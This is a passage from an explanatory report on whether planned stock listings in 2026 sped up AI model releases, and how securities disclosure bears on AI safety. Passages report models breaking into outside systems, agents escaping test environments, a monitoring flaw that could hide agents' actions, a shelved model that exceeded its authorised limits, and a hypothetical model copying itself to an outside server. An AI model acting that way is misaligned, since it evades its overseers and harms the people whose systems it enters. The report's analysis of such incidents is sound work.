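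Three years may be too optimistic, because OpenAI has signed commitments to spend around $750 billion on compute by the end of the decade. It told investors in February that it aimed to spend about $600 billion by 2030. Revenue could cover much of this if it grows as OpenAI hopes, from about $35 billion in 2026 to $105 billion in 2027, according to NTV. But growth has stalled since September, largely because of the weak reception of its latest model, GPT-6.2.

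OpenAI could still afford a short delay to one model. At $50 billion a year, it takes in about $4.2 billion a month. If a new model raised that by a tenth, releasing it a month late would cost about $420 million in revenue. A run of delays would be far more expensive if it persuaded investors that OpenAI was falling behind, because the company will need to raise more money from them.

### Brockman's memo

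In his memo of 3 December, Brockman, now OpenAI's president, told staff that their "north star" would be "time-discounted revenue", meaning that a dollar soon counts for more than a dollar later. He told them to consider a project's effect on revenue before starting it and to stop chasing "proxy metrics" such as weekly users, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*. He said most projects should aim for results in about six months, because "two years is an eternity in AI". When the same spending could bring either more users in one region or more expected revenue in another, staff should choose the revenue.

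Brockman also wrote that staff should resist pressures that "get in the way of the mission" and promised to "thread safety and security through everything we do", as Mint reports. OpenAI will keep some long-term projects, such as AI for developing drugs. He argued that revenue pays for the research and computing that make new capabilities cheaper for everyone.

The memo is about which projects to choose, and it doesn't change the committee's powers or the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety issues. But many decisions never reach the committee. A manager choosing between a safety project that may take two years and a feature that customers will buy this spring now has clear instructions about revenue and only a general promise about safety. The new measure also counts a late launch as a loss, even if the same revenue eventually arrives.

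It is also evidence that staying private does not keep such pressure away. Before it had set a date for listing, OpenAI told its staff to expect scrutiny from public investors, and it may have wanted more revenue anyway because it was missing its targets and struggling to raise money. Waiting to list spares OpenAI a daily share price and quarterly forecasts. Altman's remarks about private companies might suggest that OpenAI needs several years to improve its safety practices. If so, its cash and the memo's six-month horizon leave it little time.

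### What would survive a listing

Selling shares to the public would not cancel any of the main protections. Most could change with the consent of the Foundation's board, which OpenAI could request before or after listing.

| Protection | Direct effect of a listing | How OpenAI could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation's sole power to appoint directors | None | The Foundation gives up its Class N shares or agrees to reduce their rights |
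| The committee's power to halt a release | None | The Foundation's board reduces the committee's authority or replaces its members |
| The rule that only the mission counts on safety | None | The company changes its charter |
| Independent directors in the majority on the company's board | None | The company's board takes a generous view of who is independent |
| The Foundation's share of the company's value | Falls if the company issues new shares | The company issues more shares later |

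OpenAI would be a controlled company after listing, because the Foundation appoints all the directors. The exchange would not require a majority of independent directors, but OpenAI's agreement with California does, along with independent committees for audit, pay and board nominations.

The rule on safety decisions may be easier to change than the Foundation's rights. The memorandum lists charter changes that need the Foundation's written approval, such as changes to the mission or to the Class N shares, but doesn't name this rule. The approval requirement may still cover the rule if it is in the same article of the charter as the mission. If not, the Foundation could still replace directors who proposed to drop the rule, and California could sue over a broken agreement.

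Investors might ask for some of these changes in return for paying a higher price, since OpenAI will need their money. But Anthropic sold its shares above the planned price range while giving public investors almost no control, so OpenAI could reasonably refuse.

Who can stop a release after a listing depends heavily on documents that OpenAI will have to publish with its prospectus. The SEC requires a company to attach its charter and most of its important contracts, and to describe the votes that each share class carries. These should show whether anyone besides the Foundation can remove directors, and what Class B holders can vote on. They may also include the contract behind the committee's approval right, which would show what happens if managers and the committee disagree about whether a decision concerns safety. The prospectus must also disclose Altman's pay and shareholdings as chief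 executive. He received no shares in the restructuring. If OpenAI gives him a large stake before it lists, halting a release could cost him a lot of money, and he would still sit on the board that can overrule the committee.

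## Did the race to list change what companies released or held back in 2026?

Plans to list may have moved a few launches by days or weeks in 2026, but the release dates don't show that these plans sped up AI companies' model releases overall. Anthropic updated each of its main model lines about as often after filing for a listing as before, while OpenAI left a longer gap between flagship models. Both companies also stopped some training after their models broke into other organisations' systems, and OpenAI shelved a model it had planned to release in October.

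### Releases, pauses and filings

A flagship is a company's most capable model at the time, or the top model in one of its main lines. Anthropic has two lines. It recommends Claude Opus for most everyday work and Claude Fable for the most demanding tasks, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). Claude Mythos is the same model as Fable without the safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and only authorised organisations can use it.

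| Date | Company | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 November 2025 | xAI | Releases Grok 4.1 | Release |
| 24 November 2025 | Anthropic | Releases Claude Opus 4.5 | Release |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI | Releases GPT-5.2 | Release |
| 2 February 2026 | xAI | Becomes part of SpaceX | Merger |
| 5 February | Anthropic | Releases Opus 4.6 | Release |
| 5 February | OpenAI | Releases GPT-5.3-Codex | Release |
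| 24 February | Anthropic | Drops its unconditional pledge to pause | Safety framework |
| March to early July | OpenAI | Releases GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Release |
| April | Anthropic | Limits Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations | Withheld model |
| April to July | Anthropic | Releases Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | Release |
| 1 June | Anthropic | Submits a confidential draft prospectus | Listing |
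| 8 June | OpenAI | Announces a confidential draft prospectus | Listing |
| 9 June | Anthropic | Launches Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5; later withdraws them for a time under a US government directive | Release |
| 12 June | SpaceX | Lists on Nasdaq | Listing |
| 9 July | xAI | Releases Grok 4.5 | Release |
| 24 July | Anthropic | Releases Opus 5 | Release |
| 12 August | xAI | Releases Grok 4.6 | Release |
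| 18 August | OpenAI | Discloses a two-week training pause and says it is rewriting its safety framework | Pause; safety framework |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Discloses halted cyber evaluations and paused training environments | Pause |
| 1 September | Anthropic | Releases Fable 5.1 | Release |
| 3 September | OpenAI | Begins to release GPT-6 Astra | Release |
| 12 September | OpenAI | Rules out a listing in 2026 | Listing |
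| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Pauses training of its most capable models | Pause |
| 22 September | Anthropic | Releases Opus 5.5 | Release |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Press reports say it has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Withheld model |
| 26 October | Anthropic | Publishes its prospectus | Listing |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Releases Fable 5.2 and the restricted Mythos 5.2 | Release |
| 10 November | xAI | Is still training Grok 4.8 | Technical delay |
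| 17 November | OpenAI | Releases GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Release |
| 19 November | Anthropic | Lists on Nasdaq | Listing |
| 3 December | OpenAI | Tells staff to prepare for life as a public company | Listing |

### The gaps between flagships

If the prospect of a listing had made Anthropic and OpenAI hurry, each company should have released its flagship models closer together after the two filed in June.

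| Models | Gap before filing | Gap after filing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 73 days (4.5 to 4.6) | 60 days (5 to 5.5) |
| Claude Fable | No earlier model | 84 days (5 to 5.1), then 69 days (5.1 to 5.2) |
| OpenAI's GPT models | 56 days (5.2 to 5.3-Codex) | 75 days (6 Astra to 6.2 Astra) |

The pace of Opus releases changed little. Anthropic released three versions in the 169 days from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5, or one every 56 days on average. The drop from 73 to 60 days is no larger than the difference between Fable's two release gaps, both of which came after the filing.

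Across its two lines, though, Anthropic released a new flagship every 38 days on average between June and November, so customers and safety testers faced more frequent launches than in the winter. Most of the increase came from adding Fable alongside Opus, and Anthropic had already built Fable 5 when it filed, since it launched the model eight days later.

OpenAI, by contrast, slowed its releases. It released three flagship models in the about five months after GPT-5.3-Codex, roughly one every seven weeks, but GPT-6.2 Astra came almost eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra. The gap would have been shorter if OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned.

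SpaceX went public without a new flagship model. xAI had released only interim versions since Grok 4.1, and Grok 4.5 reached the public on 9 July, according to PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026). That was almost four weeks after the listing, too late for the launch to raise the offer price. Grok 4.6 followed 34 days after Grok 4.5.

xAI then slowed down for reasons unrelated to caution. On 10 November, Musk said that Grok 4.8 was still in training and that rewriting the underlying software "took some extra time", as The News International's *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.8 featuring a full C++ stack rewrite* reports. He also admitted that the model wasn't as good as Opus 5.5. Long gaps can therefore come from engineering trouble as easily as from longer safety tests, which limits what any of these intervals can show.

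### Companies that were already on the stock market

Google's and Meta's shares traded throughout the period, so a new listing can't explain changes in the pace of their releases. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 93 days later. It then shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro and didn't announce its next top model, Gemini 4 Argon, until 30 September 2026, 223 days after 3.1 Pro. It restricted access to Argon, which thezvi wrote in late October was still in its evaluation period. Google kept releasing smaller Flash models in the meantime.

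Meta launched Muse Spark in April and later delayed another Muse model. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, attributed the delay to safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

Long delays are evidently possible even for companies with shareholders. But both of these companies have other income and are controlled by their founders, so they could wait more easily than a company that sells little besides its models.

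The Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax are closer to Anthropic in this respect. Each released a new model 17 days before its January listing and a second one 34 days after it.

| Company | Last model before listing | Listing | Next model | Gap between the models | Previous gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | GLM-4.7, 22 December | 8 January | GLM-5, 11 February | 51 days | 83 days |
| MiniMax | M2.1, 23 December | 9 January | M2.5, 12 February | 51 days | 57 days |

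These releases look more like a rush to market than anything at the American companies. Zhipu's gap shrank by more than a month, and both companies had something new to show investors just before the sale. But Chinese New Year, which fell on 17 February, could explain the February releases, though not the December ones. Alibaba and ByteDance also launched models shortly before the holiday, and they had no listing to prepare for.

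Zhipu and MiniMax also publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If they find a flaw after a release, they can't withdraw copies that others have downloaded, so a hurried launch is harder to correct than one at Anthropic or OpenAI.

### Launches before Anthropic's offering

The most direct evidence of pressure is a Reuters report from 18 September, *Exclusive-Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (Wang, Hu and Vinn, 2026). It cites three people who said that Anthropic was considering releasing a new model to counter GPT-6 Astra's momentum. Some investors had begun to doubt that Anthropic still led in AI for businesses. At companies using the expense service Ramp, Astra already accounted for about 13 per cent of AI spending, compared with 8 per cent for Fable.

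Anthropic released Opus 5.5 four days after the report. If this was the model under discussion, it must have been nearly finished by then, so Anthropic was probably deciding when to launch it rather than whether to skip months of work. One source said Anthropic was weighing the model's safety as part of the decision. The company declined to comment, and no source said it had shortened a test.

Anthropic had been expected to sell shares in October, but Inc. Russia reports that it chose November partly to give investors third-quarter results and show that it was keeping up with Astra. Opus 5.5 can't have contributed much to those results, because it came out nine days before the quarter ended. Investors were also expected to ask how slower releases would affect Anthropic's finances. Its advisers and existing shareholders said the effect would be small because models already on sale bring in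 most of the revenue. They were selling the shares, so they had an interest in saying this, but they weren't publicly asking for faster launches.

The launch date of Fable 5.2 looks more suspicious, but it is weak evidence that the offering determined when the model came out. Anthropic launched it two weeks after publishing its prospectus and ten days before trading began. At a rate of one flagship every 38 days, a launch would fall within that 24-day window about 63 per cent of the time by chance.

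OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra two days before Anthropic's shares started trading, although it did not go public itself that year. According to TechCentral.ie (2026), OpenAI was trying to finish a private funding round before Anthropic went public. A rival's listing can thus put pressure on a private company, because the two compete for many of the same investors.

OpenAI also had ordinary business reasons to launch. Fable 5.2 had beaten GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was cheaper and scored higher on a general index, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026).

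The companies cut prices in the same weeks. Anthropic lowered Fable's price to $8 per million tokens (pieces of words) that a customer sends and $40 per million that the model writes, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Eight days later OpenAI cut GPT-6.2 Astra's prices by 20 per cent to match. The Paypers reports that OpenAI had also cut prices for its cheaper models and told investors that the cuts increased usage.

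More usage makes a company look better to investors, but lower prices bring in less revenue per task. A company that only wanted to improve its next quarter's results might have kept prices high. Identical prices eight days apart suggest that the companies were competing for customers, and the approaching share sale may have intensified that competition.

### Looser promises to pause

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is its published set of rules on which safeguards a model needs before training or release can continue. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't provide the required safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).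 Instead, the company promised to publish Risk Reports and plans for improving its safety work.

The new policy's timing is consistent with Anthropic preparing to list. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Anthropic had hired lawyers for a possible listing, and the company submitted its draft prospectus 97 days after the policy took effect. An unconditional promise to stop work would have been awkward to explain to new shareholders.

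Anthropic gave a different reason. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors were racing ahead. The same argument would apply to a company with no plans to sell shares. That week, Anthropic also refused the Pentagon's demand that it drop its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The refusal put government business at risk, which a company concerned only with its listing would probably have avoided.

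Whatever the motive, the new condition makes Anthropic unlikely to pause alone. The investors who spoke to Wang and colleagues expected the lead to pass repeatedly among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In September Anthropic was losing ground to Astra, so under its own rule it would have had little reason to pause alone. Its chief executive was warning at the time that the industry was moving too fast.

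OpenAI had already included a similar clause in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The clause predates OpenAI's draft filing by 14 months, so the filing didn't prompt it. OpenAI isn't publicly known to have used the clause.

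In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had just had to disclose that one unreleased model had helped break into Hugging Face and that another, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. A revision was probably unavoidable after that, whether or not the company was preparing to list.

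### What the companies paused or shelved

OpenAI began pausing work straight after the Hugging Face attack in July. It stopped running its frontier models on research tasks in which they could execute code. For two weeks it also suspended reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the largest planned run stayed on hold after that, while smaller ones continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and began to release GPT-6 Astra six days later.

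OpenAI said that its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no figure, so outsiders can't compare this cost with what the company might have lost by not pausing. The pause also wasn't an example of foresight, since OpenAI itself found that its training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour behind the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

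On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until 1 October. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that some agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these flaws before it resumed training.

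METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study the risks of advanced AI, said in October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its products' safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The review is a reason to doubt that 11 days were enough, though OpenAI might well have restarted just as soon even if it hadn't planned to raise money.

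OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of restraint. In internal tests the model didn't reliably stay within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI gave up its planned October launch even though it was looking for investors and Anthropic had just released Opus 5.5. But Altman had already ruled out a listing in 2026, so the case doesn't show whether OpenAI would shelve a model a few weeks before its own share sale.

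After OpenAI shelved one model, customers waited about seven weeks longer for a successor, but the company still sold a model with more dangerous abilities that autumn. GPT-6.2 Astra was OpenAI's first public model with a "High" rating for its ability to speed up AI development, and OpenAI rated it Critical for cybersecurity, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters for the release.

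Anthropic also paused some work while it was preparing to list. In July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. It then halted external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It published that post on 31 August and released Fable 5.1 the next day. The pause didn't delay that launch, though it may have slowed later models.

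Anthropic avoids some of the conflict between caution and revenue by selling each of its most powerful models in two versions. Most customers get Fable with its safeguards, and approved organisations can apply for Mythos, which lacks some of them. This lets the company earn money from a model before it is willing to give everyone the model's full abilities. The arrangement works only if the safeguards hold, and it doesn't help with a model that might misbehave during training.

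### Amodei's call to slow down

Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, 44 days before Anthropic published its prospectus. The essay followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". In it, Amodei warned of swarms of AI agents that could take over the internet and outpace human control. He wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models' abilities, and proposed three steps:

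- outside evaluators who work inside AI companies
- coordination within the industry on the pace of progress
- cooperation between countries.

Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators. Altman said he agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment, while Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Zuckerberg implied three days later that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

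Amodei's essay calling for slower progress gave investors a new reason to worry about growth, so a chief executive who cared only about the offer price would be unlikely to have published it then. But Astra was winning customers from Anthropic at the time. A slowdown that applied to everyone would have hurt Anthropic less than slowing down alone, and it might have held back a rival with more momentum. The essay is therefore evidence that Amodei would accept some commercial risk to argue for caution, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic would give up sales.

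Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay and Fable 5.2 in November, so the agreement between Amodei, Altman and Musk had produced no visible slowdown in launches by the time Anthropic listed. The releases don't strictly contradict Amodei, who wanted the whole industry to slow down, not Anthropic alone.

The outside evaluations have at least given investors and the public useful facts. In early November, METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before, largely with the help of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). Fable 5.2 came out four days after the report.

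On the day of the listing, Amodei compared AI development to a car that used to go 60 miles an hour and can now go 200. He said Anthropic had in effect chosen to drive at 90 and devote the surplus to "building the model in the right way". The figures are only an analogy, but even by his account Anthropic is moving 50% faster than it used to.

### Other explanations for the year's events

Security failures explain the pauses better than stock-market pressures do. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped work after their models broke into real systems or escaped restrictions, and OpenAI resumed when it judged its repairs sufficient. There is no sign that a filing or a funding round determined when a pause began or ended, though the companies might have handled these failures differently if they had not needed investors.

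Governments also influenced what customers could buy. Gangwar (2026) recalls in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* that Anthropic had to pull earlier Fable and Mythos models because of government directives. Anthropic didn't choose that interruption, so it isn't evidence of the company's own restraint. After the Hugging Face attack, members of Congress proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which gave companies another reason to show they could stop a dangerous system themselves.

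Faster research could explain all of the increase in Anthropic's launches. If the company now develops models twice as fast, a gap of 73 days should shrink to about 37, and its two lines together produced a flagship every 38 days. The close match is partly luck, since the two figures measure different things, but it means Anthropic could have released models this often even without planning to list. The gaps also don't show how much changes between versions. If a company's research speeds up but its release schedule stays the same, its testers have the same number of weeks to examine a more capable model.

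Competition was already speeding up releases before any of the companies filed to go public. In early December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI after Google released Gemini 3, and GPT-5.2 followed within two weeks. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day, 5 February. Competition alone could also explain why the two companies launched eight days apart in November.

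A listing could still have added to this rivalry, but its effect is very hard to isolate. Anthropic and OpenAI filed within a week of each other, and the Hugging Face attack, a major security failure, came about a month later, so comparing the months before and after June would mix the effects of the filings and the attack. SpaceX is only one more case, and its AI business was rebuilding its software for part of the year. Companies also choose when to file, and may do so when they already have a strong model on the way.

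The number of days between launches is a poor measure of care. It would be more useful to know when each model finished training, how much testing time the safety team asked for, and how much it got. Companies rarely publish this information. They do announce pauses, which make them look responsible, but a test cut from four weeks to two might never become public. The public record therefore probably overstates restraint, and it doesn't rule out that managers at Anthropic or OpenAI hurried a particular test to please investors.

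## Does public-market disclosure make unsafe conduct more costly?

Securities law punishes a company for misleading investors about a danger, not for creating it. A listed AI company that accurately describes a model's hazards and releases it anyway has broken no securities rule. Disclosure can still make carelessness more expensive, because customers and regulators also read what a company tells its investors, and managers may have to defend those statements in court. But most AI safety failures aren't on the list of events that a company must report quickly.

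### What investors must hear, and when

A company's prospectus must describe the material risks of buying its shares. After listing, the company normally files quarterly reports within 40 or 45 days of the quarter's end, and a longer annual report with audited accounts and updated risk factors. It must also report certain events on Form 8-K within four business days, such as the departure of its chief executive or a material cyberattack.

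Form 8-K has no item for AI safety incidents. The closest item, for cyberattacks, covers unauthorised activity that endangers the company's own systems or data. If a model escaped its test environment and broke into another company's systems, the victim might have to report the attack, but the developer might not.

Companies have no general duty to publish everything investors would like to know. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024) that staying silent doesn't break the main anti-fraud rule unless the silence makes something the company did say misleading. Investors who sue under that rule must also show that the company deceived them knowingly or recklessly.

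The standard for a prospectus is stricter. If it contains a material false statement or omits a material fact that was required, the company is liable even for an honest mistake. Directors and banks can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. Buyers can recover at most the difference between the offer price and what the shares are worth when they sue.

Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares at $83. If a safety problem missing from its prospectus pushed the price 10 per cent below $83, the company could owe buyers up to $9.4 billion. But the shares closed their first day at $97.17, and a 10 per cent fall from that price would leave them above $83, so buyers could recover nothing under this rule.

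A company can face penalties for what it tells investors about safety, separate from the costs of the unsafe conduct itself. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle SEC charges that, after the first 737 MAX crash, it had misled investors about the plane's safety. It neither admitted nor denied the charges. The penalty was about 1 per cent of the crisis's direct cost to the company.

### When a near miss is "material"

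A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The Supreme Court said in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on its probability and its size, compared with the company's activity as a whole.

Suppose a model at a company worth $1.3 trillion copies itself to an outside server during a test. Engineers delete the copy six hours later. Nobody is hurt, and the clean-up costs $20 million. The engineers conclude that the same weakness has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster that would cost the public $500 billion and the shareholders $130 billion.

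The expected harm to the public is $5 billion, and most people would want to know about a risk that large. The expected loss to shareholders is $1.3 billion, or 0.1 per cent of the company's value, and share prices often move by more than that in a morning. Managers could argue that the incident isn't material and choose not to disclose it. Investors' lawyers would reply that a company that can't contain its models may soon face new laws and lose customers, and a court might agree. The argument against disclosure would be stronger if the laboratory belonged to SpaceX, where AI brings in less than a fifth of revenue.

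In March 2018, Google found a flaw in its social network, Google+, that had exposed private data from up to about 500,000 accounts. Its parent company, Alphabet, told investors in its next quarterly reports that its risk factors hadn't materially changed. The Wall Street Journal revealed the flaw that October. A federal appeals court let a shareholder suit proceed in 2021, reasoning that a warning that something could go wrong may mislead investors if it already has. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024, although Google+ had contributed little to its earnings.

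That gives companies a good reason to mention past failures as well as possible ones. Anthropic concedes in its prospectus that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). NDTV Profit reports that the prospectus also says Anthropic caught what it called a Chinese state-sponsored group in September 2025 using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to try to break into about 30 organisations.

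### What Anthropic and SpaceX told investors

Anthropic's risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in its October prospectus, compared with 38 of more than 250 pages in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words of risk factors at Anthropic, 50,400 at the quantum-computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 at Meta when it listed. The finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News that long lists of risks are common when companies go public. Quantinuum's total suggests that the length of a risk section depends more on lawyers' habits than on how dangerous a product is.

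The more important difference is what the warnings are about. Anthropic tells investors that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if companies don't develop and run it with proper safeguards. It attributes this concern to people inside and outside the company, and the passage gives no probability. Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 per cent, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). thezvi complains that the prospectus plays down the danger to make Anthropic sound like a normal company.

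SpaceX writes at length about more familiar AI problems such as explicit images, defamation, privacy and regulators' investigations. It warns that Apple and Google could remove its apps from their stores, and says the US Federal Trade Commission is asking how it tests chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers. It also lists "AI deception" among its risks. But many of its warnings concern harm that people have already complained about, whereas Anthropic also describes harm that hasn't happened yet.

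Anthropic says that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it can't guarantee it will identify every ability it should restrict. Before the prospectus came out, an analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* had advised investors to check whether stronger safeguards could ever slow product releases. Investors can learn from the warning about judgement calls that safeguards could slow a release, but not what test result would cause a delay or how long it might last.

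The prospectus repeats Anthropic's position that any slowdown in AI development should cover the whole industry. thezvi also reads the prospectus as making AI that improves AI the core of the business plan, and as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it.

Anthropic is more specific about the dangers of that plan. Claude does a growing share of the company's coding and research, including safety research. Anthropic warns that if Claude misbehaved in this work, it could introduce weaknesses into the training of future models. Models have also become better at hiding their objectives, so the company's ability to measure whether they do what people intend "may decline".

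Anthropic added to this passage on 2 November, a week after publishing the prospectus. It said it might soon reach the point its safety framework defines as a dramatic speed-up driven by AI, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026). It based this on internal measurements and on what it expects of its next models. It had not found that any current model crossed the threshold, but it was still evaluating the data. It also admitted that it had been slow to notice large increases in its speed of development in the past, and might be again. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic doesn't expect Claude to be able to design new frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight, and that it is considering changing its framework to keep people in control.

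### Do such warnings inform investors or protect the company?

Brian Mulberry, a market strategist at Zacks Investment Management, told Boston 25 News that the law makes companies disclose their risks clearly so that people can decide whether to invest. The State of AI, a little-known website, says that talking about extinction used to have no downside for Anthropic and even helped its brand, but that the company makes the same claims in a prospectus, where it could be held liable for them.

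The passage from 2 November is the best evidence for this view. Only Anthropic could have known what its internal measurements showed, and the admission that it had missed earlier accelerations is unflattering. The sale gave it a deadline and a reason to be accurate, though it might eventually have published the same facts without a listing, as AI companies sometimes do in reports on new models.

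Warnings also protect the company that gives them. Courts often dismiss claims about a failed forecast if the company attached specific warnings to it. Congress wrote a stronger version of this protection into law in 1995 but excluded initial public offerings. Anthropic's prospectus therefore gets only the courts' version, while its later reports can get both. Each extra risk factor makes it a little harder for an investor to claim surprise. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* satirised this practice in September with a mock risk factor about the collapse of civilisation.

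Readers can also take a warning about extraordinarily powerful AI as an advertisement for it. 凤凰网 mentions sceptics' view that a prospectus promotes a company as well as disclosing its risks, and that the claim about self-improving models might be sales talk. Investors weren't frightened away, as Anthropic priced its shares above the planned range 16 days after adding the passage.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects instead that the prospectus treats harm to the public only as a possible cost to Anthropic. He is a business dean at Tufts University and keeps a register of 103 AI risks with the charity Oxfam, which includes the case of a Polish doctor who lost skills after relying on an algorithm. Chakravorti finds that the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of skills. He wants Anthropic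 to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about the harm its products do to everyone else.

Chakravorti is right that the prospectus is written for investors, and the near-miss example shows how much it could leave out as a result. His proposal would give the public a separate document. But if Anthropic also chose its contents and nobody checked them, that document might be no more reliable than the statement that benefit corporations already have to produce.

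A specific warning can both inform investors and protect the company, so the two views are easier to reconcile than they seem. For example, "We have failed to notice this before" tells investors about a past failure and protects Anthropic if it fails again. A vague warning protects the company less and tells investors almost nothing. Courts tend to dismiss general boasts, such as "safety is our priority", as statements no investor would rely on. A company's lawyers will therefore prefer such boasts to specific promises, because a company that promises a four-week test can get into legal trouble for running a two-week one.

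### How share prices have reacted

Disclosure would strongly deter unsafe conduct if investors sold their shares after every safety failure. The record of how investors respond to AI safety failures is short and hard to interpret.

| Date | Event | Fall in the shares that day | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 February 2023 | Google's chatbot Bard makes a factual mistake in an advertisement | Alphabet, 7.7% | Fear of losing searches to Microsoft |
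| 24 October 2023 | California suspends Cruise's driverless taxis after one dragged a pedestrian | General Motors, Cruise's owner, about 2% | Quarterly results and a growing strike |
| 26 February 2024 | Criticism grows of historically false images from Google's Gemini | Alphabet, about 4% | Doubts about Google's position in AI |
| 1 August 2025 | A jury orders Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash involving its Autopilot | Tesla, 1.8% | The S&P 500 index fell 1.6% |

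The largest fall in market value, about $100 billion, followed a harmless mistake about a telescope. Share prices moved much less, if at all, after a death and a serious injury. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but investors seem to have cared more about whether Google was falling behind in AI than about whether people were hurt.

Investors react when a failure drives customers away. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Its shares fell 11 per cent on the first day and were down by more than a third two weeks later, though they recovered within about five months. Share prices usually fall less after data is stolen. *Risk Management, Firm Reputation, and the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms* (Kamiya, Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2021) found that shares fell by about 1 per cent on average when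 a company disclosed an attack on its customers' financial data. A 1 per cent fall in Anthropic's value would be about $13 billion.

OpenAI and Anthropic were both private when their models broke into other organisations in 2026, so there was no share-price reaction to measure in the year's most relevant incidents. Both companies still published accounts of what happened. OpenAI's account was long and embarrassing, and securities rules did not require it.

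### Whistleblowers

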